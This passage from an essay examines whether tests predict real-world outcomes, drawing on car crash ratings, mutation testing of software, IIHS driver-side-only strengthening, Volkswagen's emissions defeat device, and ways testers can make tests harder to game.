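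The evidence for front tests is weaker. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars, but not in every group of vehicles. In 2012, IIHS added a harder front test, the small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11% for acceptable cars, and 5% for marginal ones, which could easily be due to chance.

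The effect is small partly because the researchers counted all frontal crashes, while the test imitates only one kind. If that kind caused a quarter of the deaths, and the rating made no difference in the other crashes, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48% reduction in deaths from the kind of crash the test imitates.

Front ratings are also useful only for comparing cars of similar size. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* explains that each car in a front test hits a fixed barrier, so its own weight determines the energy of the crash. A small car with a good rating may be more dangerous to be in during a real collision than a large car with a worse one.

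European car safety ratings have also been checked against real crashes. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* describes Lie and Tingvall's study of two-car crashes. The risk of severe or fatal injury differed significantly between cars with different ratings, but the risk of minor injury did not.

Two studies of adults in rear seats found no clear benefit from better side-impact ratings. In *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, 58% of rear passengers in good-rated cars died, compared with 55% in poor-rated ones. But the study included only crashes in which somebody died, so it would usually miss crashes in which a good-rated car saved everyone inside. *Side impact motor vehicle crashes* included crashes without deaths and still found no steady trend. Serious or fatal injuries were most common in cars rated acceptable, at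 8.2%, and less common in cars rated good or poor, which had similar rates. Only 411 of the cases had a rating, so this is weak evidence against the test, but the strong results for drivers don't establish that better ratings also protect rear passengers.

### Artificial and real software faults

Mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, has a similar problem. Tests that are good at catching planted faults may not be good at catching real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) investigated this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs.

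For each fault, they compared the program's tests with and without a test that exposed it. If adding this test also caught artificial faults that the other tests had missed, they counted the real fault as matched. They found a match for 73% of the real faults and examined the other 95 by hand:

- 25 would need a stronger version of an existing rule for creating artificial faults. In one of them, the program looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last.
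- 7 would need a new rule.
- 63 had no obvious rule that could imitate them.

The 73% somewhat overstates how well artificial faults stand in for real ones. Some of the added tests ran code that no other test had reached, where they would probably catch many artificial faults. Of these tests, 94% caught additional artificial faults, compared with 59% of the other added tests. The researchers also started with 1,179 bug fixes and kept only the faults they could reproduce and isolate.

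*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) got a similar result at Google, where artificial faults matched 70% of 1,502 high-priority bugs. This is stronger evidence, because the existing tests had already run the faulty code without exposing the bugs. The study also took a lot of computation, as the researchers needed nearly 400,000 artificial faults and ran groups of tests more than 33 million times.

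Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that Just and colleagues had not controlled for the number of tests in each set. A larger set catches more faults of both kinds just because it is larger. When Papadakis and colleagues compared sets of the same size, they found only a weak correlation between catching artificial faults and catching real ones. Fewer than 1% of the artificial faults behaved like the real ones, so the rest mostly added noise to the score.

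But the sets with the highest scores still caught significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size. Engineers can therefore use artificial faults to improve their tests, but a small difference in score is a poor reason to prefer one set over another.

More realistic artificial faults may help. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 851 real bugs to compare faults written by AI models with faults created by fixed rules. The AI-written faults had a real-bug detection rate of 76%, compared with 44% for the rule-based faults. However, many more of the AI-written faults were unusable because the altered program would not compile.

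*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined about 100,000 tests written by 11 AI models. Models whose tests caught more artificial faults on average also tended to write tests that caught more real ones, with a correlation of 0.86. The number of tests made little difference. Among tests from the same model, though, the correlation was weak.

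These results apply only when the program given to the model is correct. If the program already contains a bug, the model may write tests that treat the bug as intended behaviour. In one case, a function should have treated two identical pieces of text as equal, but a bug made it return "false". Given the faulty code, a model wrote a test that required "false", so the test would pass with the bug present and fail once somebody fixed it.

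### Strengthening only the side that gets hit

A test that predicts real outcomes can become less informative once designers know exactly what it measures. After IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. But IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, so the rating did not measure protection on the passenger's side.

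IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings in the same test on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's cabin caved in up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side test, and its door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely.

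The RAV4 and the Rogue had visible differences between their two sides. Two other SUVs looked the same on both sides but also caved in much further on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used thicker or different material on the driver's side. Engineers therefore couldn't find the problem just by looking under the bumper. Some asymmetry also has a legitimate cause, since the parts that hold the pedals and steering wheel can brace the driver's side.

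The passenger seat is often empty, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so improving that side first was not cheating. The driver-side ratings remained useful for drivers, as the 2023 study showed. But a buyer who assumed a good rating covered both front seats could have been badly wrong.

The older moderate-overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's width, didn't create the same gap between the driver's and passenger's sides. IIHS tried it on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and another SUV, and both did well. Other organisations run that test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so a manufacturer selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. At the time, only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

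### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of exhaust gases, but their software ran it fully only during official emissions tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as saying that the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

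According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen's cars met the emissions standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted putting defeat-device software in nearly half a million vehicles, starting with the 2009 model year (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*).

Volkswagen's cars would have passed the official emissions test every time, so repeating it would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions in 2014 by measuring the cars in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes how federal and California regulators then demanded an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had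 a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests.

The makers of the SUVs had at least made their cars safer for drivers, whereas Volkswagen's software improved its cars' results in emissions tests without making them any cleaner on the road.

### Remedies and their costs

Testers can make test conditions harder to predict. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA told manufacturers it was adding checks designed to find such software. IIHS could toss a coin to choose which side of a car to crash-test. A manufacturer that had strengthened only one side would then have a 50% chance of being caught, and IIHS would not need to crash more cars.

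But with a coin toss, two equally lopsided cars could get different ratings by luck, and buyers wouldn't know which was better. Testing both sides would be fairer but would take twice as many crashes. Secret conditions also make it harder for honest engineers to know what they have to achieve, and may make a failing result harder for regulators to defend in court.

Measuring safeguards in use avoids the question of whether the test is realistic. It exposed Volkswagen because a 40-fold difference is far too large to blame on traffic or weather. A car that emitted 20% too much would be harder to catch, since emissions on the road vary with speed, hills and temperature. The main drawback is that the harm comes first. Volkswagen's cars had been polluting for years before anyone measured them, and Teoh and Lund's comparison is based on the deaths of 357 drivers.

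Testers can also revise a test after studying incidents, as the FAA did when it added a bird test at a lower fan speed. By the 2012 to 2014 model years, 93% of cars had a good rating for side crashes, so the rating no longer helped buyers much in choosing between cars. Side crashes still caused about a quarter of deaths among people in passenger vehicles. Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez (2015), in *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts*, therefore studied real crashes in which people were seriously hurt in good-rated cars.

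In 2021, IIHS introduced a harder side test with a heavier, faster barrier that carries 82% more energy than the old one. The barrier also bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors, as the fronts of real SUVs and pickups do. *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (IIHS, 2021) covers 20 small SUVs that had all earned good ratings in the old test. In the new test, only one was good, while nine were acceptable, eight were marginal and two were poor.

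The revised test came 18 years after the original, and manufacturers will probably have to redesign doors and airbags to do well in it. The 70% figure applies to the old test, and researchers can't calculate an equivalent for the new one until enough cars rated under it have crashed.

### Where nobody has checked

Comparable follow-up studies appear to be missing for several important tests:

- Every certified jet engine has passed its bird tests, so there are no failing engines in airline service to compare with the others.
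- Investigators have reliable times for only a handful of real aircraft evacuations, far too few to compare with demonstration times.
- Airports can't count the weapons that their screeners miss, and the results of covert tests are mostly secret.
- The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health recorded who clicked on fake emails, not whether the same people fell for real ones.
- AI developers publish scores for resistance to jailbreaks, but no public study seems to have compared these with how often people misuse each model.

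Some of these gaps would be easier to fill than others. An employer could compare its staff's clicks on fake emails with their reports of real attacks, and AI developers could give independent researchers counts of confirmed misuse. But staging more bird strikes would not produce the missing record of strikes in service.

Researchers in deep learning, the method behind modern AI models, routinely use artificial faults as substitutes for real ones. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025), nobody had systematically compared the two before. The study found that faults planted in the training data or training program resembled real faults more closely than faults planted in a finished model. But engineers don't have to retrain a finished model for each fault, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that this method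 was about 150 times faster.
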